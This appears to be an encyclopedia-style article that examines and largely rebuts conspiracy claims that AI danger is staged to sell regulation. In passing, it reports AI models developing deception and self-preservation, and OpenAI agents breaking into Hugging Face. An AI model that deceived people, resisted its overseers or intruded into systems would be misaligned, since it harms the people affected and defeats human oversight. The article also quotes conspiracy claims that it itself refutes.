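# Conspiracy narratives about AI safety advocacy and regulation

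## Conspiracy narratives and the "Hegelian dialectic" formula

AI safety advocacy is the public effort to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters ask for testing of new systems, regulation and, in some cases, a slowdown or pause in development. Many think people could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans. Some speak of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

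Critics of AI safety warnings often say that the danger is small or that the remedies would do more harm than good. Some writers, investors and politicians go further and say that a powerful group is coordinating the warnings to manipulate the public. Dan Fournier has argued that elites staged the danger to sell regulation. Others see proposals for AI treaties as a route to world government, and still others accuse AI companies of spreading fear for profit. One version calls the process a "Hegelian dialectic", a term borrowed from philosophy, or "problem-reaction-solution". It holds that rulers create or exaggerate a problem, wait for public alarm, and then offer a solution they had planned from the start.

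### The warnings and appeals

The narratives mostly concern a handful of public appeals, all of them recent.

- March 22, 2023: in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures.
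- May 30, 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.
- October 22, 2025: the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.
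- June to November 2026: company leaders called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) gives the order of events: a call from Anthropic in early June, remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman in late July, and on September 12 an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with which Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

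In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

Connections between these appeals are easy to find. The Future of Life Institute organised two of the appeals. Amodei and Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and called for a slower pace in 2026, and their companies sell the technology they warn about. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described both companies as racing toward possibly record-size stock-market listings, though OpenAI had put off its own for the year while it continued its safety work.

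The signatories also want different things. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the 2023 letter did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), Silicon Valley did not heed even this limited request. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. His own plan would not halt training. It would put outside evaluators inside the companies and then seek agreements, among companies in democratic countries and among governments, on the rate of progress. The 2025 statement calls for prohibition. Its signatories include people with little else in common politically, and Hardin (2026),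 in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists both Steve Bannon, the former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

### What makes something a conspiracy theory

The philosophical article *Conspiracy Theories* opens with the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, in which Guy Fawkes and a small group of others planned to blow up the English Parliament and kill the king. The article uses the case to distinguish conspiracies from conspiracy theories. In a conspiracy, a few people secretly join forces for an unlawful or damaging purpose. A conspiracy theory, on what the article calls the neutral definition, is any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause. By this definition, the ordinary account of the Gunpowder Plot is a true conspiracy theory. The rival account, that government agents staged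 the plot, is also a conspiracy theory, and some people still believe it.

Many scholars add conditions. *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth* includes two well-known versions. The political scientist Michael Barkun requires that the group act covertly and for a malevolent end. Joseph Uscinski, another political scientist, requires that the conspirators be a small group of powerful people who act in secret for their own benefit and against the common good. The physicist David Deutsch (2003), in his blog series *Conspiracy Theories*, emphasized causation, with the theorist alleging that powerful people planned the events and brought them about. Deutsch's condition matters a good deal for the AI case because the claim that companies manufactured the danger itself goes much further than the fairly modest claim that they meet privately to align their public statements.

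None of these conditions makes a conspiracy theory false by definition, and scholars disagree about whether the term should imply falsehood. *How conspiracy theories are defined*, a systematic review of academic definitions, found that only a minority contain an explicit negative judgment. One definition covers only allegations that are unverified and relatively implausible, and others require weak evidence or faulty logic.

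The case for a negative definition is based on how people use the term "conspiracy theory". The accepted account of the September 11 attacks describes a secret plot by a small group, yet hardly anyone calls it a conspiracy theory. People reserve the term for the claim that the US government was behind the attacks. Usage also changes with opinion. Many journalists and scientists at first called the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory a conspiracy theory, but it was later taken more seriously. The philosophers Napolitano and Reuter tested ordinary usage in a series of experiments and concluded in favour of a negative definition. But *Some problems with particularism*, which reviews their work, notes that around a third of participants seemed to favour a descriptive definition, and that the design of the studies makes the other results harder to interpret.

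Most analytic philosophers treat "conspiracy theory" as a descriptive term, according to *Salient semantics*, and a standard example is Watergate, the 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's offices and the cover-up in which President Nixon took part. A theory that the White House was hiding its role was a theory about a conspiracy, and it was not irrational. On the other side, *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth* treats Watergate as a case where the label sounds wrong, because people stop using it once they believe the story. Both observations can be correct, since the first concerns the kind of explanation a claim offers and the second concerns what speakers imply when they use the label.

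The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* distinguishes generalists, who follow Karl Popper in thinking that a claim loses credibility simply by being a conspiracy theory, from particularists such as Charles Pigden, who want to judge each theory on its own evidence. Tsapos defends a neutral definition in a doctoral thesis. A neutral definition is better for claims about AI companies, because if "conspiracy theory" meant "false theory", applying the label would assume the answer to the question under investigation. In the neutral sense, a conspiracy narrative is a story that explains public events by the secret, coordinated and self-serving action of a powerful group, and some such stories are true. The generalists still have a point about how likely a theory is before anyone examines the evidence, since a plot that needs thousands of people to keep quiet is less likely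 than one that needs five.

### Four questions to ask

A story about manipulation usually contains several claims, and its tellers tend to offer evidence for one of them as if it supported the rest. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Did the people coordinate?
2. Did they hide that they were coordinating?
3. Do they disbelieve what they say in public?
4. Do they pursue an aim that they conceal?

In 1964 the historian Richard Hofstadter wrote about a group of men from Bagdad, Arizona, who had driven to Washington to testify against a gun-control bill, an episode retold in an H.W. Wilson volume on conspiracy theories. The bill's champion, Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, wanted tighter rules on the sale of firearms by mail. He had an obvious reason, since Lee Harvey Oswald, the alleged assassin of President Kennedy, had bought a rifle by mail under a false name. One of the Arizonans nevertheless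 told the senators that a subversive power was using the bill to bring the United States under a socialist world government.

Dodd and the bill's other supporters certainly coordinated, as people must to pass a law. Senators recruit allies, line up witnesses and prefer to hold hearings while the public is paying attention. Dodd's side did this in the open, and the man from Arizona was able to object because the hearing was public. Their coordination is also no evidence that Dodd secretly thought mail-order rifles were harmless. The claim about a world government would need evidence such as an internal document or a participant's testimony, but the Arizonan had only the bill, its timing and his suspicion.

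Sincere belief and concealment also commonly occur together. A donor who funds a campaign anonymously conceals their role but may believe all of the campaign's claims. A chief executive may sincerely fear a technology and also hope that the resulting rules will burden smaller rivals, which is one form of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it governs. Proof of that hope would establish a concealed aim, but it would not show that the fear was insincere, because people often believe things that are convenient for them.

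Insincerity is usually the hardest of the four to establish, since it concerns what people privately think. The best evidence is private messages that contradict public statements. Building AI while claiming to fear it is weaker evidence. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described companies and countries under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and a person in that position may keep building something frightening. This explanation could be an excuse, but it is possible, so conduct alone does not show whether someone is sincere.

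In Watergate, the answer to all four questions was yes. The burglars and the people who paid them coordinated and hid their coordination. Nixon publicly denied taking part in the cover-up, but White House tapes later showed that he had. He made the denials to save his presidency. Investigators had to establish each point separately.

Coordination is the easiest thing to find in AI safety advocacy, because advocates organise people. An open letter is coordinated by design and names its signatories. Shared funders, shared staff and a common publicity firm are worth knowing about, because they help show how many of the voices are independent. If the people involved kept those ties quiet, the ties are also relevant to claims of concealment.

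### What Hegel meant by dialectic

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) was a German philosopher who thought that ideas and forms of social life develop through their own internal conflicts. In his view, a concept that is thought through consistently proves incomplete and turns into its opposite, and a richer concept then keeps what was right in both. His *Science of Logic* begins with the plainest example, the idea of pure being. Because pure being has no qualities, it cannot be distinguished from the idea of nothing. Each idea keeps turning into the other, and this movement is itself a new concept, becoming.

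The best-known social example is the relation of master and slave. Two people fight because each wants the other's recognition. Killing the loser would leave no one to give it, so the winner enslaves him instead. The master is still unsatisfied, because the recognition comes from someone he does not regard as an equal. The slave, meanwhile, reshapes the world through work and finds in the results a kind of self-awareness that the master lacks. The conflict can end only when each recognises the other as free.

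Most people meet Hegel's dialectic as a three-step scheme in which a thesis produces its antithesis and the two combine in a synthesis. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Hegel, Georg Wilhelm Friedrich* (2024) still explains it that way, but most specialists do not. *Thesis, antithesis, synthesis* (2013), a blog post on the phrase, traces the change to a 1958 article by Gustav Mueller, after which almost all of Hegel's interpreters rejected the idea that Hegel used the scheme. In 2007 Donald Verene wrote that no first-rate Hegel scholar spoke of it as Hegel's. The three terms come from an older contemporary, Johann Gottlieb Fichte, and Mueller blamed their attachment to Hegel on Heinrich Chalybäus, who lectured on recent philosophy in the 1830s. However, in 2012 Leonard Wheat claimed to have found twenty-eight such triads in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* and ten more in *The Philosophy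 of History*.

Even if Wheat is right that the triads are there, the conspiracy formula gets the dialectic wrong in a more basic way, because it turns a description of how conflicts unfold into a technique for causing them. In Hegel, nobody is in charge of the process. The contradiction arises inside an idea or an institution without anyone planting it there, and philosophers understand it only afterwards. Hegel's image for this late understanding was the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, which flies only at dusk. In *Don't mess with Hegel*, an opinion piece in Kali Tribune, Branko Malić argues at length that Hegel's dialectic is not a method of planning. Malić is not defending elites. Malić thinks they often do set groups against each other, and objects only to blaming Hegel for it.

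### How the phrase came to mean problem-reaction-solution

The story behind the formula is much older than the use of Hegel's name for it. In 1797 the Scottish physicist John Robison blamed the French Revolution on the Illuminati, a short-lived Bavarian secret society. Hahn's *John Robison, the Illuminati, and the beginnings of a global superconspiracy theory* traces the start of global conspiracy theories to Robison's claim.

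The most destructive version, *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, appeared in Russia a century later, in 1903. This forgery claims to record Jewish leaders planning to rule the world. The supposed plotters spread hatred and economic crisis until exhausted peoples accept their government, which matches the problem-reaction-solution formula. In the 1950s the Canadian writer William Guy Carr spread the conspiracy theory that Freemasons, Illuminati and Jews were behind international communism. Later authors often wrote of "international bankers", a phrase many of their readers would have taken to mean Jews. Sandell, in *Behind right-wing conspiracy theories*, noticed that the far right had also become interested in real organisations such as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. This interest added some checkable facts to the old stories.

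"New World Order" became the common name for this family of theories, in which a hidden elite is building a totalitarian world government. Woodrow Wilson and Winston Churchill had used the phrase for the new balance of power after a world war, and H. G. Wells used it in the 1940s for a world state with a planned economy, which he favoured. In the 1960s the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group, taught that one cabal controlled both sides of the Cold War, the US and Soviet governments, and meant to use the United Nations to create a single world government.

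Malić traces the last step, calling the conflict a dialectic, "in all probability" to Antony Sutton, a British-born economic historian who wrote in the 1980s about Skull and Bones, a secret society at Yale University. Sutton claimed that its members backed opposing sides in wars and revolutions to control the result, and he credited the method to Hegel. The attribution to Sutton is a guess, though a reasonable one.

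Until the early 1990s these ideas circulated mainly on the militant anti-government right and among fundamentalist Christians who expected the Antichrist. On September 11, 1990, President George H. W. Bush spoke to Congress of a "new world order" after the Cold War, and people who already feared a world government took the phrase as a confession. The television preacher Pat Robertson published a best-seller called *The New World Order* the next year, and militia groups, late-night radio and the early internet spread the theory further. David Icke, a former English footballer and sports broadcaster, did most to popularise the name "problem-reaction-solution". *Problem Reaction Solution* (2025), a blog post, credits Icke with this and presents the formula as a reinterpretation of Hegel. Icke's books of the 1990s treat the *Protocols* as a genuine plan. He attributes it to an Illuminati elite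 rather than to Jews, and denies being antisemitic.

By 2010, authors could use the formula without arguing for it. *Hegelian Thinking and World Politics* (2010), an article from the Christian ministry Amazing Discoveries, moves from Hegel to "those who pull the strings of world control" in a few lines.

Because part of this ancestry is antisemitic, stories that put a small circle of financiers behind every crisis deserve extra scrutiny. But the ancestry is poor evidence about any individual who applies the formula to AI, since many of them may never have heard of Carr or the *Protocols*. It also doesn't show that a claim is false.

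### Why the formula is hard to refute

An observer can see someone describe a danger, the public become afraid, and someone propose a remedy. The same things happen when the danger is real. Doctors who detect an epidemic warn people, people worry, and the doctors recommend measures. Engineers do the same after a bridge collapses. The pattern is therefore almost no evidence of whether anyone staged the problem.

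Probability theory makes this more exact. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a given danger is staged, $G$ the hypothesis that the warning is genuine, and $E$ the observation that a warning, public alarm and a proposed remedy followed one another. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid G)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(G)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of staging before considering the pattern, and the fraction before it measures how strongly the pattern favours staging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting odds are 1 to 100, that staged dangers always show the pattern, and that genuine ones show it 80 percent of the time. The pattern then multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25, raising them to 1.25 to 100. Someone who ends up convinced must have started out nearly convinced or have other evidence.

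Users of the formula would reply that the decisive sign is a solution that existed before the alarm, but one would expect sincere advocates to plan early as well as schemers. In the AI case, a proposed solution often did come first. The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014, nine years before its pause letter, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes working on AI's risks as early as 2016. But people who have worried about something for years usually have proposals ready when the public starts to worry too, just as fire-safety campaigners want sprinkler laws before a fire.

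Believers can easily fit facts that seem to contradict the formula into it. The 2023 extinction statement came with no particular policy, but a believer can supply one from a later proposal. Laboratories ignored the pause letter, but a believer can answer that the plan was still at an early stage. When people who issue warnings contradict each other, as Amodei and the 2023 signatories do, a believer can treat the disagreement as the staged clash of thesis and antithesis. One definition in *How conspiracy theories are defined* describes such theories as "epistemically self-insulating against disconfirmation". Here, believers insulate the theory by giving each new fact a role in the plot, so that no fact can count against it.

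Rulers do sometimes stage crises. On August 31, 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Hitler used this and similar incidents to justify invading Poland the next day. Historians accept this account because Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, described it and named who had ordered it in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials. For AI, comparable evidence would be a participant's account of faking an incident, or internal records showing that the people who warned of a risk had tested for it and privately concluded that it did not exist.

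## The claim that AI danger was staged to sell regulation

Fournier (2026), in *Meet ‘Scientist AI’ from LawZero*, explicitly applied the "Hegelian Dialectic" to AI. Dan Fournier, who writes commentary on Substack, posted the piece there on April 23. It is about the Canadian non-profit LawZero and Scientist AI, the system it is developing. In the full title, Fournier calls the system a "Know-it-All AI God" and says the Gates Foundation is bringing it to the public. In the introduction, Fournier blames a "power-hungry Epstein-ruling class", a reference to the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

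### Fournier's three steps

In Fournier's scheme, the problem is the message that unchecked AI will doom humanity, the reaction is the belief that someone must regulate or control it, and the solution is for many governments to govern AI together. Fournier admits that this may look too simple, but says that headlines about AI's dangers are "conditioning the masses with fear campaigns".

The evidence for the first step is mostly quotations. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls the competition to build advanced AI "a suicide race". Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero and has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, says that building smarter machines with a drive to preserve themselves would be "like creating a competitor to humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that now works on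 AI risk, expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The quotations are public and real, but Bengio and Yudkowsky are describing what would happen if people built such machines. Fournier's paraphrase ("humanity is doomed!") leaves out that condition. They warn people because they think people can still choose not to build the machines.

Fournier correctly reports that Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Gates signed the 2023 extinction statement. The statement called the risk a "global priority", which Fournier takes as a demand for action by many governments. Fournier asks why such clever people would hand the problem to incompetent officials instead of using their own expertise, and answers that the warning "sets the tone and basis for regulation".

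Most of the remaining evidence comes from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. Three of the CBC reports that Fournier cites cover warnings: Hinton's remark in May 2023 that an AI takeover "would mean the end of people", the extinction statement later that month, and Hinton's estimate, which the CBC reported in January 2025, of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years. Alarming headlines about AI are easy to find, so to show that there was a campaign, Fournier would have to compare these reports with everything else the CBC published about AI in those twenty months.

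The second step is supposed to show the public reacting. Fournier's main evidence is another quotation from Bengio, who said in 2023 that it was urgent to think about "greater governance and public policies", so the same man supplies both the warning and the reaction to it. The public appears only in a remark by François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, who said that people in the street wanted action now. Champagne was explaining why the government had issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies while it worked on a law.

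For the third step, Fournier lists bodies that might coordinate the rules, among them the United Nations and the G7, and writes that "the solution is always about obtaining more control". This is a general belief about governments, and Fournier offers no internal document or witness to support applying it to AI. The reporting that Fournier cites is evidence against such coordination. More than 60 countries met in Paris in February 2025 to set a common agenda for AI, and the CBC reported that some of them were "diverging sharply". Canada's AI bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session. Fournier replies that officials are probably writing a new one, which may well be true and would be normal after a bill fails.

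### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero on June 3, 2025. The launch announcement (LawZero, 2025) described a team of more than 15 researchers and said the organization was founded in response to evidence that the most capable AI models were developing deception, self-preservation and goals their makers did not intend. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio dates his change of direction to 2023, when he saw how fast private laboratories were moving and concluded that nobody knew how to make sure advanced AI would not harm people.

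Most of the large AI companies are building agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, break agency into three ingredients. Intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so that a weighing scale has almost none and a chatbot with internet access has many. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as a chess engine prefers winning. The team wants to build a system with a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. The design has several parts:

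- Before training, the developers rewrite the data so that claims carry their sources. The system does not learn that the Sun goes round the Earth. It learns that Ptolemy wrote so. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would tend to repeat them, while this one should only learn more about the people who make them.
- One component, the estimator, gives the probability that a statement is true. During training it never receives feedback about what its answers led to in the world, so it should have no way of learning to slant them towards a result.
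- Another component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments, which the estimator then judges. The generator may produce misleading arguments, because the safety of the system depends on the estimator being neutral.

One intended use is as a guardrail. An operator could ask how likely another AI's next action, such as running a piece of code, is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when a published prediction of a bank run starts one. The researchers' remedy is to ask the estimator what the probability would be if it gave a particular answer, but they acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

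Scientist AI is supposed to give probabilities and to show uncertainty where information is missing, which is far from the "never wrong" oracle that Fournier describes. It treats an expert's statement as something the expert said, which may be false, so it is not supposed to "Trust the Science" in the sense of the title either.

Fournier's mockery does fit some of the publicity, however. On its home page, LawZero promises a system without hidden goals, "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment", although a central problem in the method remains unsolved. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said that Scientist AI "works purely on the basis of facts", like an objective scientist. Fornasiere and colleagues also write that access will have to be "restricted and regulated" to prevent misuse, and that public users might have to stay in a "fact mode" limited to what the system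 treats as known. It's reasonable to ask who would hold the unrestricted version, and who would decide what counts as known.

### Who pays for it

The donors named at LawZero's launch were the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work, since renamed Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Gates Foundation was not among them and did not found LawZero. Twelve weeks later, on August 25, 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms to support the development of Scientist AI.

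Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant, but that the total it had raised had grown from US$30 million at launch to more than US$35 million. The grant was probably not much above US$5 million, or about a seventh of the total. Fournier is right that the foundation funds Scientist AI, but "brought to you by" suggests that the foundation owns the project, when it is one of at least six backers.

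Governments turned out to matter more than Gates. According to the Government of Canada's February release *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), ministers from the two countries had discussed working with LawZero, and their declaration identified its research as a possible area of cooperation. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that Ottawa would back the laboratory, which could not yet say how much money it wanted.

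On September 16, nearly five months after Fournier's post, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. It also reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called that Monday for a world body to oversee the AI industry.

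Fournier expected governments to coordinate on AI, and in this case they did. But the ministers talked about sovereignty, jobs and advanced research capacity at home, which are the usual reasons for national industrial policy and fit badly with a plan to dissolve national control.

The public money has also changed how LawZero describes itself. At its launch, it said that its non-profit status kept it "insulated from market and government pressures". Its current home page thanks "government partners" and mentions only market pressures. LawZero is not fully insulated from those either. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a profile of the laboratory in The Logic describes staff working on products to sell. These are good reasons to watch how independent LawZero remains, and LawZero or its partners published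 nearly all of them.

### Coordination, concealment, sincerity and aims

Some of the people in Fournier's story did coordinate, and Tegmark, Bengio and Gates are not wholly independent voices. Bengio and Gates signed the same statement in 2023, and Gates's foundation later paid for Bengio's research. Tegmark's institute organised the 2023 pause letter, which Bengio also signed, and then became one of LawZero's first donors.

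They hid very little of this. The signatures are public, and LawZero announced the Gates grant in a press release. LawZero withheld only the size of the grant, as charities often do.

Fournier offers no private remark by Bengio or Hinton that contradicts their warnings. Fournier tries to show insincerity indirectly, by arguing that experts who really feared AI would use their own expertise. This would count for something if the experts had only lobbied, but Bengio did apply his expertise to the problem, and LawZero is the result. The post attacks both his appeals to governments and his own technical work.

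Fournier presents regulation as the hidden aim, but Bengio had openly called for it on the CBC. Fournier also alleges a further aim, control for its own sake, but the only support for it is the word "always."

### What staging would predict

The order of events fits a staged danger and a real one almost equally well, so the staging claim needs evidence that sincere concern would not produce. The strongest would be insiders who left and reported that the fear was an act. People from AI companies have come forward, but to warn of the danger. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* mentions several researchers from large developers who had said in the preceding weeks that the technology might "kill all humans", potentially within a decade. Believers can answer that these researchers are also pretending, but they would then have to explain why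 no insider has come forward to say the fear was staged.

If the problem had been staged, its solution should also have been ready, or nearly so, but Scientist AI was not. Bengio began the research in 2023, as public warnings were increasing, and launched the laboratory two years later. In 2026 his colleagues still described the work as under way. A planner who already had a world system of AI control would be very unlikely to have waited for a team of 15 people to invent its central component.

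Other observations look significant but do little to distinguish the hypotheses. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he now saw a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. We would expect someone who had staged the problem to announce a solution at about this stage, but we would expect the same of a scientist who had worried for three years and then had an idea that seemed to work.

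Fournier's article also contains a weaker claim. Fournier writes of the advocates of international rules, "Never let a good crisis go to waste", a phrase that describes people who exploit a crisis but need not have invented it. Such opportunism is common in politics, and writers can suspect it in the AI debate without claiming that anyone faked the danger. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that "fear can harden law into tyranny" when democracies turn to emergency powers. It points out that Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI rules, has invested in AI companies, and then considers Thiel's argument anyway.

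Schlott, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, recounts a conversation with Tegmark and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur. Etzioni was "terrified" that politicians, driven by a fear that "cynical forces" were fanning, would regulate something they do not understand. That is close to Fournier's language. Yet Etzioni, like Tegmark, thought that AI should be regulated, and one can believe that cynics profit from a fear without thinking it baseless.

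### Hohmann, Adams and Jaxen

Other writers tell the story differently and disagree about which part of it is fake. In June 2026, Anthropic called for AI companies to find a coordinated way to pause. Leo Hohmann, who writes a newsletter for conservative readers, wrote in *CEO of major AI company calls for ‘global pause in AI development’* that the call had "the look and feel of a psyop". "Psyop" is short for psychological operation, and in these narratives it means a staged event that manipulates the public. In his account, its purpose was to convince people that someone in the industry cares about their jobs and privacy.

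Hohmann accuses Anthropic's executives of insincerity about the dangers of AI, but plainly thinks AI is dangerous. Most of the post concerns Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates for the police. Flock has said that it has contracts with local governments in more than 5,000 American communities and performs over 20 billion vehicle scans a month. Hohmann also describes Palantir, a data-analysis company with contracts across the federal government, and quotes a CNET report that dozens of cities cancelled their Flock contracts in 2026. The surveillance is real and the objections to it are serious, but they do not show whether Anthropic's executives believe their warnings about a later and different danger. Hohmann's only evidence that they do not is the proposal's "look and feel".

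Mike Adams, founder of the website Natural News, goes much further. In an October 2026 interview with the online host Maria Zeee, summarized in his newsletter, healthranger, he argued that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are manufacturing stories about rogue AI so that a frightened public will accept regulation. In his account, the regulation would restrict open-source models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The establishment wants this, he says, because such models would let people discover what it hides. His example is that mRNA vaccines are toxic, a claim that large safety studies contradict.

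Adams compares the plan with the founding of the US Food and Drug Administration. He dates the founding to 1906 and accuses the agency of outlawing natural medicine to benefit drug companies. The 1906 law banned adulterated and mislabelled products, and herbal remedies stayed on sale. Adams says the plan's final aim is depopulation, because elites no longer need human minds and want to stop paying for benefits. He connects this to the war in Ukraine and to data centres, which he believes companies build above aquifers to drain them.

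Rules for AI could burden open-source developers more than large companies, and a person can oppose them for that reason alone. But the claim that companies invent the incidents has been harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face is a main distributor of the open models that Adams wants to protect, so it had a strong reason to expose a staged attack meant to outlaw them. OpenAI also keeps its strongest models closed, so if the incident justifies restricting anyone, it justifies restricting OpenAI at least as much as open-source developers.

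The summary contains no such evidence for or against the depopulation claim. That claim adds several further assertions, and the whole story holds only if all of them are true. Five independent claims that each had an even chance of being true would all be true only about 3 percent of the time.

Adams's message also fits the problem-reaction-solution pattern. He warns that a staged AI cyberattack on diesel refineries could bring American society to a standstill, and he proposes a "great decentralization transition" to decentralised money, open-source AI, homegrown medicine and off-grid energy as the remedy. Fitting the pattern doesn't show that Adams is staging anything, and it doesn't show that Bengio is either.

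Jefferey Jaxen makes the most limited claim of the three. In a short programme notice that October, he wrote that Gates, Barack Obama and Senator Bernie Sanders were all calling for AI regulation, and that an unknown AI insider had suddenly gained the attention of every major network with the message that AI could kill us all. He asked, "Who put him in the spotlight—and why now?" The question is fair, and there is separate evidence about the publicity and timing of the insider's resignation. But the question concerns only how the warning reached the public, and answering it would not show whether the warning was true.

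### Fearing both AI and its regulation

These writers fear both AI and the rules that would restrain it, which is mostly consistent because they fear the same people in both cases. Hohmann sees AI as a surveillance tool that governments and companies already share, and calls asking the companies for safeguards "the fox guarding the henhouse". Adams distinguishes AI by its owner, seeing a model on a home computer as a source of freedom and arguing that regulation would hand the whole technology to the other side. Fournier expects the official safe AI to be the instrument of control.

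A left-wing essay goes further and denies that there is any machine to fear. The newsletter realleft republished it in November 2026 from another newsletter, A Plague on Both Houses. The essayist ridicules the journalist Chris Hedges for describing AI systems as colluding in secret, and thinks it absurd that anyone could manufacture thought outside a human brain. The essayist argues that AI's owners really want "control over what people see, what they believe", a phrase borrowed from a speaker at a German conference, and that regulation would help them by allowing only the biggest companies to count as responsible enough to develop AI. The essayist also asks why people obsessed with control would submit to regulation, and answers that they would be regulating themselves, since governments are their junior partners.

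The monopoly argument is worth testing against actual laws. The essayist denies that machines think, but this matters less than the essayist supposes, because the agents got into Hugging Face's systems whatever one calls the process that directed them.

People who fear AI but reject public rules for it still need a practical way to limit it. Hohmann's own evidence suggests regulation by local government. The cities that dropped Flock's surveillance cameras did so through public bodies, in Bend, Oregon, after heated council meetings, and Hohmann urges readers to press their local officials. This works against cameras, but it could not do much about a model that a company trains in one state and sells everywhere. Adams's answer is for individuals to become self-sufficient, which would protect them from dependence on AI companies but not from an attack on a refinery.

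### How the texts travel

Fournier, Hohmann, Adams and Jaxen all publish on Substack, where writers can email subscribers without going through an editor. Texts also move between outlets. Adams first made his claims as a guest on someone else's programme, and his newsletter then carried a written summary that directs readers to the video site BrightVideos. The left-wing essay appeared elsewhere before it reached realleft's readers. People who see a claim in three places may think it has been confirmed three times, even if it has one origin. The same complaint is fair when made about Tegmark, Bengio and Gates.

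Some of these writers ask for money too. Hohmann invites readers to buy a subscription or donate through the fundraising site GiveSendGo, and Jaxen calls the newsletter reader-supported. Alarm may help them raise money, as it may help an AI safety charity, but the income is not evidence that either is pretending.

The writers also reuse older disputes. Fournier's "Trust the Science" is a slogan from the COVID-19 pandemic, and Adams moves from AI to vaccines in one argument. Jaxen's notice puts its AI item next to one questioning whether climate change caused floods in Tibet and Nepal, and the essay in realleft includes a joke about climate concern in its second paragraph. A reader commenting under Jaxen's notice brought up Event 201, a pandemic simulation that the Gates Foundation helped organise in October 2019, and wondered whether someone had run a similar exercise for AI data centres.

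Readers who already believe that officials and Gates staged the pandemic need little new evidence to believe the same about AI, since the same sort of experts are again asking for global action, with Gates among the funders. In the probability calculation for staged and genuine dangers, their belief about the pandemic raises the starting odds. A reader who starts at even odds, instead of 1 to 100, ends at 1.25 to 1, or about 56 percent. That reader may feel that the AI warnings have confirmed the theory, although they have raised its probability by only six points.

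## The claim that AI treaties are a route to world government

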